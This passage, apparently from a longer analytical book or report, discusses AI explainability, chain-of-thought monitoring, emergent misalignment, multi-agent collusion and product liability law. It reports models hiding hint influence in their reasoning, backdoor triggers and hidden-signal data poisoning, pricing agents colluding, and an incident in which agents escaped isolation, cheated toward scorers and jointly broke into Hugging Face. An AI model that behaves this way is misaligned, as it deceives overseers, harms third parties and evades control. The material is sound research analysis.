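If a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans, people can supply some of the backing for the network's explanations. They can hold the bank responsible for false reasons, and they can build up a track record for the network more easily than for a person. Keenan and Sokol describe the popularity of counterfactual explanations, which specify what would have changed the outcome, such as "with a steady income, you would have got the loan". An auditor can test such an explanation by submitting the same application with a steady income. If the network still refuses, the explanation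 was wrong. She could test 10,000 applications in an afternoon, whereas a human loan officer would soon become suspicious. This is control by effects, since the auditor never examines the network's inner workings, but it only works if the explanation predicts something she can check.

It also matters why people want an explanation. When somebody asked the model in Lindsey's study how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The model had not reached 95 that way, but its explanation was still an excellent justification, because anyone can follow the method and confirm the sum. Esposito (2023), in *Explaining Machines*, mentions a related distinction by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who holds that people who contest a decision need a legal justification, which differs from a technical explanation.

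Esposito's approach is strongest where a reason is enough to justify the result. It is much weaker for anyone who needs to predict what the network will do next. If a bank cites irregular income for a refusal that was actually caused by the applicant's postcode, the applicant can find a permanent job, apply again and be refused again.

### Models that people can read

In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin drew the opposite conclusion from the gap between reasons and causes. She urged people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and instead use models designed to be interpretable, so that people can follow the calculation. She argued that a second program that described a network's calculations perfectly would make the network unnecessary, and that a less accurate one would sometimes be wrong. An explanation that matches the network in 90 per cent of cases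 misleads one person in ten, and the people it misleads can't tell that it is wrong in their case.

One of her examples is a short set of rules that predicts whether defendants in a Florida county will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system that some American courts used. A defendant can see which rule applied to him and argue that the court has counted his offences wrongly, or that his age shouldn't matter.

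Researchers disagree about whether readable models have to be less accurate. Many think they do, but Rudin called this a myth, at least for data that come in meaningful columns such as age and number of offences. In the 1990s, American researchers compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network did clearly better than a simple statistical formula, but the researchers were afraid to use the network because a readable model trained on the same data had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. Patients with asthma did better only because doctors treated them so intensively. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues applied a more flexible readable model to pneumonia data. It learned the same misleading pattern, but they could see where to correct it, and the model was about as accurate as the best black boxes they tried. The trade-off was real in the 1990s,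 but better readable models seem to have largely removed it for this task.

Esposito answered proposals like Rudin's in a single sentence, saying that readable models don't solve the general problem behind the demand for explanations. In a note she adds a dilemma from the philosopher Scott Robbins. If people already know which considerations a decision should rest on, they don't need machine learning. The pneumonia case suggests a way out, because doctors recognised a bad rule when they saw it even though they couldn't have written down the best formula in advance.

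Esposito's argument is stronger for tasks such as writing software or holding a conversation, where nobody has built a readable model that performs nearly as well as large neural networks. Keenan and Sokol point out that readable models also take more effort and more knowledge of the subject to build. But a loan decision or a hospital risk score usually depends on a modest number of meaningful facts, so it seems reasonable to expect anyone who wants to use a black box in such cases to show first that a readable model does worse.

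### Do stated reasons match what moved the answer?

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Some developers monitor this text for bad behaviour, which works better when the text mentions what influenced the answer.

Researchers usually test this by introducing an influence themselves. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer suggested by a written hint. In 69.7 per cent of these cases, another AI model judged that the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. This rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models and also varied greatly with the kind of hint. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

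| What the hint claimed | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A label attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models were most likely to mention a hint in their reasoning when it involved breaking rules, which helps anyone who reads the reasoning to catch cheating. They were least likely to mention social pressure, so a reader checking whether a model was just agreeing with an authority would often find no sign of it.

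Young also searched for words connected with the hints. They appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suspects that models suppress this information. A simpler explanation is that the answers were short because the instructions asked only for a choice among four options. Either way, the gap is a difficulty for Esposito's theory, because many users see only the final answer.

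These percentages depend heavily on the method. A second way of judging the same cases, which combined a word search with a panel of three AI models, gave 82.6 per cent overall. For one model the two methods gave 68.3 and 98.9 per cent. An earlier study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in 2025 found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's rate in Young's test was 74.8 per cent, and Young thinks it was higher partly because his hints were more explicit.

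Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. A network's calculations involve more than a few sentences can hold, so any written account leaves things out. They tested three fairly small models, and at least 80 per cent of the explanations failed the hint test. But when they replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots, the answer often changed, so the reasoning had contributed to it. They also let the models try repeatedly. In 16 attempts, one model had an almost 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once, but the others stayed below 50 per cent, and extra attempts hardly helped with other kinds of hint.

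They are right that an omission is different from a lie, but a success rate over 16 attempts makes the explanations seem more reliable than they are. If each attempt had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it is about 89 per cent, yet someone who read a single explanation would usually not learn of the hint. An incomplete reason can also mislead as badly as a false one. The loan applicant's income may have counted against her a little, but if nobody mentions the postcode, she will try to fix the wrong thing.

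Chains of thought may become less useful for monitoring models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that the company's newest model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that models would keep getting harder to monitor as they became more capable. The prediction rests on two indirect measures, namely how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write.

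### Looking for causes inside the network

Researchers in interpretability try to regain control of causes by working out what happens inside a trained network. Their best evidence comes from interventions, in which they predict what changing a feature will do and then change it. Lindsey and colleagues asked their model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found features for Texas that were active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had not helped to cause the original answer, the swap should have made no difference.

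Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and that even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They also traced the calculation in a more readable substitute for the network, and the substitute doesn't always match the original. An engineer with a similarly partial understanding of a boiler wouldn't claim to control the causes of its behaviour, but she might still prevent some explosions.

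### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is a good test of how useful such knowledge is. The term refers to a model behaving badly in general after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training, known as fine-tuning, on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention the flaw.

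After the extra training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new tasks. But it also began to praise Nazi ideology, give violent advice and claim that AI should enslave humans, in response to harmless questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none before the extra training. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50 per cent.

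Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security class. Both insecure versions had identical flaws, so the flaws alone can't explain the difference. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intention matters, because hiding a flaw from the user looks like an attempt to harm them, whereas providing one on request looks like help.

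An engineer who tested only the model's coding would have missed the broader change. Even wider tests might not be enough, because the researchers could also train a model to misbehave only when a message contained a certain word, which a tester might never use.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of this misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity down into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any time.

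1. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most in models trained on bad advice.
2. They strengthened each of these in the original model and kept the 10 that most strongly produced misaligned answers without making the model incoherent.
3. They weakened the same features in the misaligned models, which then gave fewer misaligned answers.
4. They examined the texts that activated each feature. Several features corresponded to unpleasant characters, and the most powerful was one they called the "toxic persona".

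The team had selected these features for their effects, so some success was to be expected. But the features worked in several models trained on different kinds of bad advice, which would be unlikely if they were flukes. The result also fits the written reasoning of another OpenAI model, which sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona after training that rewarded insecure code. Knowing 10 features out of 2.1 million, however, shows little about what else the training had changed.

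Wang and colleagues found that further training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. This is control by effects, and it would have worked even if nobody had known about the toxic persona feature. The feature may be more valuable as an early warning, because its activity sometimes rose before the model's answers to test questions got worse.

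### Why did the lesson spread?

Several findings from 2026 suggest that a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) credits this result to Soligo and colleagues, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes research in which the broad solution was also more stable and fitted the training data better. To learn only the intended lesson, a network has to write harmful code while staying helpful everywhere else. Strengthening a harmful character that it already represents from its earlier training on human writing may take a smaller adjustment.

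*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It found that four unrelated kinds of bad training data drew on one small group of activity patterns already present before fine-tuning. Blocking these patterns during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and adding them to an untouched model produced it. Editing the weights after fine-tuning did not remove the tendency. If other researchers confirm these results, the timing of an intervention will matter as much as its target.

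Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This could help engineers choose which questions to test. Zhang and colleagues also tried different training schedules, but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. This suggests that engineers can't avoid misalignment just by changing the training schedule.

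The explanation is still incomplete. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that similar patterns in different models don't establish that the same components produce them. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have supported competing accounts with different models and data, so they can't yet be compared directly. It also reports that insecure code and bad advice lead to different kinds of misbehaviour, and that measured rates of misalignment change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. The 20 per cent figure for GPT-4o therefore describes one set of questions and one way of scoring them.

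The experiments may also exaggerate the danger in ordinary use. *Innocuous-Seeming Data* cites Minder and colleagues, who object that training only on narrow data is unrealistic and say researchers should mix in harmless examples. Wang and colleagues found that incorrect answers written by people rather than by AI caused broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent.

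One way to constrain a neural network is to keep bad examples out of its training data, but somebody has to recognise them first. Betley and colleagues produced misalignment by training on lists of numbers that a model had generated under instructions to be evil. Those lists often contained numbers with dark associations, such as 666. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a stricter test, in which researchers removed every list that contained any of 34 suspicious numbers. Training on the remaining lists could still cause misalignment, although their numbers looked harmless.

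### Studying the network from the top down

Some critics think that interpretability researchers are looking at the wrong level. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that nobody should expect to reduce a system as complex as a large network to a mechanism that people can understand piece by piece. They would start from large patterns that correspond to a concept such as honesty and study how these affect behaviour, much as meteorologists forecast storms from pressure and temperature without following individual molecules. Ashby's advice about the cluster of stars, to ask only for the facts one needs, supports the same approach.

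The history of emergent misalignment gives this view some support. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by asking a model questions, without examining its internals. The toxic persona is a fairly large pattern, which Wang and colleagues found by comparing whole models before and after training. Engineers reversed the effect even though nobody has traced every step from a flawed line of code to an answer that praises dictators.

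But a large pattern is a safe guide only while it continues to indicate the same behaviour. Meteorologists know the physics behind their measurements and can compare each forecast with the next day's weather. Developers retrain their networks often, and a pattern that signals a toxic persona in one version might signal something else in the next. Knowing how the network produces the pattern would help them predict when that could happen. Until they know this, they need to recheck the pattern after each round of training, using tests of behaviour that don't rely on it.

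## What changes when many AI agents act on one another?

Even a thorough test of one neural network shows only how that network behaves on its own. Companies now also run AI agents, models that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps, and these agents increasingly interact with other agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of safety tests, goes further and claims that nobody can predict the dangers of a group from tests of its members.

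### Two reasonable rules and a $23 million book

The problem can occur even with simple programs. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. He followed the prices for some days and worked out the rules. One seller always charged 0.9983 times the other's price, to be slightly cheaper. The other charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't own the book and planned to buy it from the first if a customer ordered it.

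Each rule made sense, but every time both programs updated, the price rose by a factor of 0.9983 × 1.27, or about 1.27. Starting at $100, the price would pass $1,000 after 10 rounds and $23 million after 52. The actual price reached nearly $23.7 million before somebody corrected it.

Against a rival with a fixed price of $100, one program would have charged $99.83 and the other about $127, and an inspector who tested either one this way would have approved it. Prices rose because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. If the second seller had used 1.001 instead of 1.27, prices would have drifted slowly down. A price ceiling in either program would also have stopped the rise, even if its owner knew nothing about the other seller's rule.

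### How groups of agents fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents are trying to do.

- **Miscoordination** occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to cooperate. Suppose two self-driving cars meet in a narrow lane. One company's cars always swerve to their left and the other's to their right, so both end up on the same side. Each company may have tested its cars only against one another and seen no trouble.
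- **Conflict** occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Suppose 100 people each ask an AI assistant to book a restaurant table in a town with 100 tables. Each assistant reserves three, to give its user a choice, and cancels two at the last minute. The first 33 users take 99 tables, and most of the others stay at home.
- **Collusion** occurs when agents cooperate although people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

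In the restaurant example every assistant already serves its user well, so making each one more obedient to its user wouldn't help. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same general point that competent agents acting rationally for the people they represent can produce poor results for everyone.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make these failures more likely:

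- Information asymmetries: one agent has information that another lacks, which can lead to deception or failed bargains.
- Network effects: a small change in a few agents or their connections changes the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training or competition favours agents with undesirable habits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops.
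- Commitment and trust: agents can't make believable promises, so they miss deals that would benefit all of them.
- Emergent agency: a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents offer attackers new weapons and new targets.

They say the factors may overlap and the list may be incomplete. The fly book is a clear case of destabilising dynamics, but it doesn't fit well under any of the three failures because the sellers' goals hardly mattered.

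In practice, agents working together often fail to coordinate. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues collected more than 1,600 records of agents working in teams and identified 14 kinds of failure, including breakdowns in communication and missing checks on results. They concluded that better models alone would not remove them all. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes redundancy instead, where several agents do the same step and then vote on the result. If five agents each err on 10 per cent of tasks independently, the majority will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But copies of one model tend to share its weaknesses, as identical pumps do, so their vote would be less reliable.

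### Do pricing agents collude without being told to?

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds and instructed each to maximise its firm's long-run profit. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit, and wrote down plans for the next round. The agents could not exchange messages, and nobody told them that the rival was also a program.

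Each unit cost 1 to make. If each firm chose its most profitable price given the other's current price, both would end up charging 1.47, while a single owner of both firms would charge 1.92. The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One version added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, but prices in the last 50 rounds still averaged about 1.69. The other warned the agent not to undermine profitability, and it led to even higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and to profits close to the maximum. A manager might easily choose between the two wordings without expecting the choice to affect what customers pay.

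The agents' plans partly explain their pricing. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an early round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. Agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. Economists have long known that this pattern can keep prices high without an agreement, because a firm that expects retaliation has little to gain from a cut.

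Testing one agent would not have revealed any of this. As the only seller in a market, GPT-4 soon found almost exactly the most profitable price, as an owner would hope. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether using it would lead a seller to collude with others, it said no.

The result is less alarming for markets in which firms use different agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments with open-source models. Similar agents charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price. The margin fell to 10 per cent when one agent was more patient than the other, and to 7 per cent when they had different access to data. Adding competitors broke up the collusion, and so did pairing a language model with an older kind of learning program. Pairing a larger language model with a smaller one did not, because one led and the other followed.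 Regulators could therefore encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithm without working out why any one agent charges what it does, but they would need to know which differences reduce collusion.

Competition may also weaken collusion. When Fish and colleagues gave one firm the wording about lower prices and the other the one about profitability, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the firm with the lower prices earned more. Each firm therefore has a reason to choose the more competitive wording. But both studies used very simple markets, and real agents may have better ways to coordinate. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which agents also had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

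### Conventions that nobody chose

A group of agents can also acquire a preference that none of them started with. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 copies of one model at random. Each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its last five meetings, and its instructions did not mention a larger group. With each of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter, even with up to 200 agents.

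All the letters were equally good, but groups chose some far more often than others. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents with no history chose each about half the time, yet groups of agents running the same model favoured one of them.

The preference for M came from how agents responded to earlier rounds. After playing M and then Q and failing to match both times, a Llama 3.1 agent went back to M 85 per cent of the time. After failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Differences like this gave M an advantage, which grew with each successful match on M.

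This suggests that the claim that group dangers can't be predicted from single agents is a little too strong. The researchers found the cause by giving a single agent different histories and recording its choices. But there are so many histories to try. With two letters, each meeting can go four ways, so five meetings give 4^5 = 1,024 histories. With ten letters there are 100^5, or 10 billion. To learn which histories matter, a tester has to watch a group.

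Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a few stubborn agents could overturn an established convention by always playing the other letter. Earlier experiments with people had found that this took about 25 per cent of the group. Among the models, it took from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. The 2 per cent figure came from groups of 48, where it amounts to a single agent. That model's agents could see only three past meetings in this test, so its results are less comparable with those of other models. In another model, groups abandoned the weaker letter without any stubborn agents.

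The general effects recur across these experiments, but their sizes vary. Fish and colleagues repeated their pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the wording about profitability, and found an average price of 1.79. In a follow-up study they found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models. Conventions formed with all four models that Ashery and colleagues tested, but the favoured letters and the tipping points differed. An operator who measures how many hostile agents a system can withstand therefore needs to measure this again after replacing the model. These groups all consisted of copies of one model choosing meaningless letters, so mixed groups arguing about something important could behave quite differently.

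Evidence from less artificial settings is only beginning to appear. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks, while researchers still knew little about which failures occur in practice. The paper studies such failures in agents given email accounts, a chat server, persistent storage and software tools.

### The Hugging Face incident

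An accident in July 2026 provided much more evidence. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on difficult cybersecurity tasks, and intended each to work alone, without internet access. Instead, many of them communicated through a shared internal service and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the attack's height, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly took part.

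Most of the agents involved had tasks that they probably couldn't solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had read that the scorer would check how they had found an answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

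Stronger barriers would have prevented this attack, because the agents could not have acted as a group without a channel between them. But the isolation failure doesn't explain what the agents did once they could communicate. They divided up the work, and one of them sent out hundreds of assignments. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One agent noted that it should not harm a real system, then proceeded after another agent told it to. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a long time to work.

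The incident was therefore an interaction effect that a failure of isolation made possible. Unlike the agents in the experiment with letters, however, these agents were not individually harmless to begin with. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems had increased during training, and that training had rewarded some of these attempts. Better tests of single agents could have revealed that tendency, though probably not how strongly the agents would influence one another. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from taking private data.

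The incident clearly meets Perrow's condition of interactive complexity. Nobody had designed the internal service for agents to communicate through, just as nobody had designed a link between the cargo and the engine on the *Dauntless Colocotronis*. The case for tight coupling is weaker. Hundreds of agents did switch to the attack within hours after one shared a method that worked. But the first message of this episode appeared on the evening of 8 July and the attack began in earnest on 11 July, and OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any point in between without damaging anything. It had not turned on its usual monitoring of the agents' written reasoning for these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

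Perrow would probably not have called it a normal accident, because he reserved that term for cases in which everyone had tried hard to be safe. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The people who handled an outage of the same service in early July did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests, and the agents were soon communicating again.

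OpenAI also paused some of its training and has since introduced a rule that works like a circuit breaker. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from the report. They had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and the investigators warn that its summaries may have made the group seem more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

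### Could people lose influence without any single failure?

OpenAI could end the incident because it controlled every agent, but nobody controls a whole economy that way. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that even incremental progress in AI could erode people's influence over the economy, culture and government until they can't recover it.

1. Markets and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
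2. AI can gradually take over many of the roles that people fill, and competition pushes companies and governments to let it.
3. As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and people have fewer ways to apply pressure.
4. The effects reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence laws.
5. People could therefore lose control of these institutions for good, even if no AI system rebels or breaks down.

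The computer scientist Andrew Critch described a similar process in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In one of his stories, companies automate their management and trade with one another ever faster, until the economy as a whole no longer meets human needs. He called such processes "agent-agnostic" because it matters little which companies take part. If regulators closed one, a competitor would take over its role. The outcome results from how the companies interact, so examining them one by one would not reveal its cause.

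The first premise can be challenged. Retired people no longer work, but they have considerable political influence in many countries because they can vote and own property. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in societies that still need most adults. Governments funded by oil may be a better comparison, since they depend less on taxpayers and many are not very accountable to their citizens. But there are exceptions, such as Norway, and political scientists disagree about how much of the pattern is due to oil.

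People could also notice what was happening and change course, perhaps with the help of AI advisers that serve them faithfully. Even faithful advisers might not be enough. In the restaurant example, each assistant made the shortage worse by serving its own user. But a deposit for each reservation would solve that problem, and societies introduce such rules all the time. This is much harder when the competitors are countries, because there is no government above them to enforce a rule. The argument is therefore strongest where competition is international, as in military technology, and weaker for matters that one government can regulate.

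*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. An economic crisis, a shortage of computer chips or a political backlash could slow the process and give people time to respond. This makes the loss of influence less certain and makes it harder to defend the claim that the loss would be permanent, though it doesn't refute the argument.

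It is also hard to know what evidence would count for or against the theory. Employment and wages are easy to measure, but people's control over their government need not rise or fall with their earnings. A more direct test would be whether people can still overrule automated decisions. A tax office could occasionally have its staff reverse a sample of these decisions and process a day's cases without the software, much as engineers start a backup pump to check that it still works. If the staff could no longer do this, the office would find out while it could still retrain them.

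## Who answers for harm when no cause can be proved?

When several systems combine to injure someone, the victim usually has to persuade a court that a particular person or company caused the injury. The cause is hardest to explain when programs interact. Legislators and judges have found ways to make someone pay with less proof of cause, partly in the hope that the threat of paying will make companies more careful.

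### One patient and three possible defendants

Imagine that Anna is in the hospital with an infection. One company's software monitors patients and raises alerts, and another's passes the alerts to nurses.

1. At 2:00 a.m. the monitoring software raises a moderate alert about Anna.
2. The hospital has set the messaging software to hold moderate alerts until 5:00, to spare nurses constant interruptions at night.
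3. At 2:20 Anna gets worse. The monitoring software upgrades the alert to severe but keeps the same reference number.
4. The messaging software treats the repeated number as a duplicate and discards the upgrade.
5. A nurse reads the original alert at 5:00. Anna survives with permanent kidney damage.

Both programs met their specifications, and the hospital had a sensible reason for its setting. But a nurse would have come sooner with a new reference number, a messaging program that compared severity, or a shorter delay.

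Anna normally has to prove that she suffered damage, that the defendant was at fault (or supplied a defective product), and that the fault or defect caused the damage. Her injury is easy to show, but to prove the rest she needs records from three organisations, each of which can blame the other two. An expert would need the hospital's settings and the exact versions of both programs to reconstruct what happened that night, and the companies may have updated the programs several times since.

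Even a perfect reconstruction would not settle whether prompt treatment would have saved Anna's kidneys. Suppose 100 patients suffer this injury after the same delay, and prompt treatment would have spared 40 of them. English courts normally require claimants to show that the delay more likely than not caused their injury. If nothing distinguished the patients from one another, all 100 claims would fail, although the delay had injured 40 people. If prompt treatment would have spared 60, all 100 could receive full compensation. French courts often compensate people for the lost chance of avoiding injury, so each patient would receive 40 or 60 per cent of full compensation and the total would be in line with the harm.

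### Ways round the missing proof

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired in the same direction and a pellet hit their companion in the eye. The companion couldn't prove which hunter had fired it. The court required each hunter to show that he was not responsible, and since neither could, both had to pay. Legislators have several other options, which they can combine.

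| Rule | How it helps Anna | What she still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | She doesn't have to show that anyone was careless | A defect, or another ground for liability, and a causal link |
| Reversed burden of proof | The defendant has to disprove fault, a defect or a causal link | Enough evidence to bring that defendant into the case |
| Presumed causation | The court assumes the causal link unless the defendant disproves it | Usually, proof of the fault or defect |
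| Disclosure of evidence | Companies have to hand over records | An expert who can interpret them |
| Joint liability | She can collect the full sum from any liable party | Proof that at least one party is liable |
| Compulsory insurance | Money is available if the defendant can't pay | A successful claim |

Presumptions and reversed burdens of proof will make some companies pay for harm they didn't cause, but without them some victims with valid claims will get nothing. It seems fairer to put the risk of error on whoever can reduce it more easily. In Anna's case, that is the companies and the hospital, because they decide what their systems record.

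### The nuclear model

Legislators faced a similar problem when they wrote liability rules for nuclear power in the 1950s and 1960s. Under the international conventions, the operator of a plant pays for nuclear damage even if it wasn't careless, and victims can't sue its suppliers. The operator can usually recover the money only from a supplier whose contract allows it or from a person who caused the damage on purpose.

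Victims therefore know whom to sue. Insurers can put all their capacity into one policy for each plant, instead of covering every manufacturer of valves and pumps for the same accident. The rule also suited suppliers, who were reluctant to sell reactor parts if one accident could bankrupt them.

In return, the law often limited operators' liability. Under the revised Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, countries must set the operator's liability at €700 million or more and require insurance or other security for it. A supplementary convention adds public money, up to a total of €1.5 billion. American operators insure each site for $500 million and share the cost of anything above that, up to a total of about $16 billion. American law lets victims sue suppliers, but the operator's cover pays any damages.

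After Three Mile Island, insurers began paying evacuated families' expenses within days. Claims for illness were much harder to win, and courts rejected ten test cases because the residents lacked adequate evidence that they had received enough radiation to make them ill. Directing all claims to the operator settles who pays, but someone with cancer still has to show that radiation caused it.

The rule also weakens suppliers' reasons to take care. Babcock & Wilcox failed to act on an engineer's warning before the accident at Three Mile Island, and under the strict form of the rule, the plant's neighbours could not have sued the company.

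The hospital is the closest equivalent to a nuclear operator in Anna's case. It chose both programs and the delay, and she knows where to find it. The hospital could pay her first and then recover money from the companies, which would keep some pressure on them. This wouldn't work for the sellers' programs that drove up the price of the fly book, because nobody operated both programs.

### The EU's new rules for defective products

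The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and explicitly counts software as a product. Its original text covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The old rules covered only products from before that day, so neither covered products launched that day. A correction in May 2026 changed the date to "after 8 December".

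Anna could use the directive against both software companies if they released their programs after that date. A program is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, even if it meets its own specification. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products on the program, including products connected to it. This test suits Anna's case better than asking which component failed, because a company that makes alert software can expect customers to connect it to a messaging system.

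If Anna presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant records, with protection for trade secrets. Article 10 then provides several ways to establish a presumption.

- The court presumes a defect if a company fails to disclose the evidence, if its product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned.
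- Once Anna has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of that defect.
- If she still faces "excessive difficulties", especially because of technical or scientific complexity, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that what it presumes is likely.

A company can rebut any of these presumptions. One of the directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) mentions machine learning as a sign of complexity.

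Requiring claimants to show only that something is "likely" will help them more in some countries than in others. German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, so this requirement substantially lowers the standard of proof there. It would help claimants much less in a court that already decides on the balance of probabilities.

If both companies are liable, Anna can collect the full amount from either one. Neither can reduce what it owes by showing that the hospital's setting contributed to the harm. The directive mostly doesn't cover the hospital, because it used the software rather than supplied it. A claim against the hospital depends on national law and usually requires proof of negligence.

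Companies also have a defence if the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available while they controlled the product. This would excuse many of the accidents Downer calls epistemic. It probably wouldn't help in Anna's case, because testing the two programs together could have exposed the problem with reference numbers. A developer would have had a stronger case if its fine-tuning had made a model broadly misaligned before anyone had reported that effect. Countries may exclude this defence, as Finland does.

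The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so someone unfairly refused a loan by a bank can't claim under it. Hugging Face couldn't claim either, because only natural persons can.

### National laws are late and uneven

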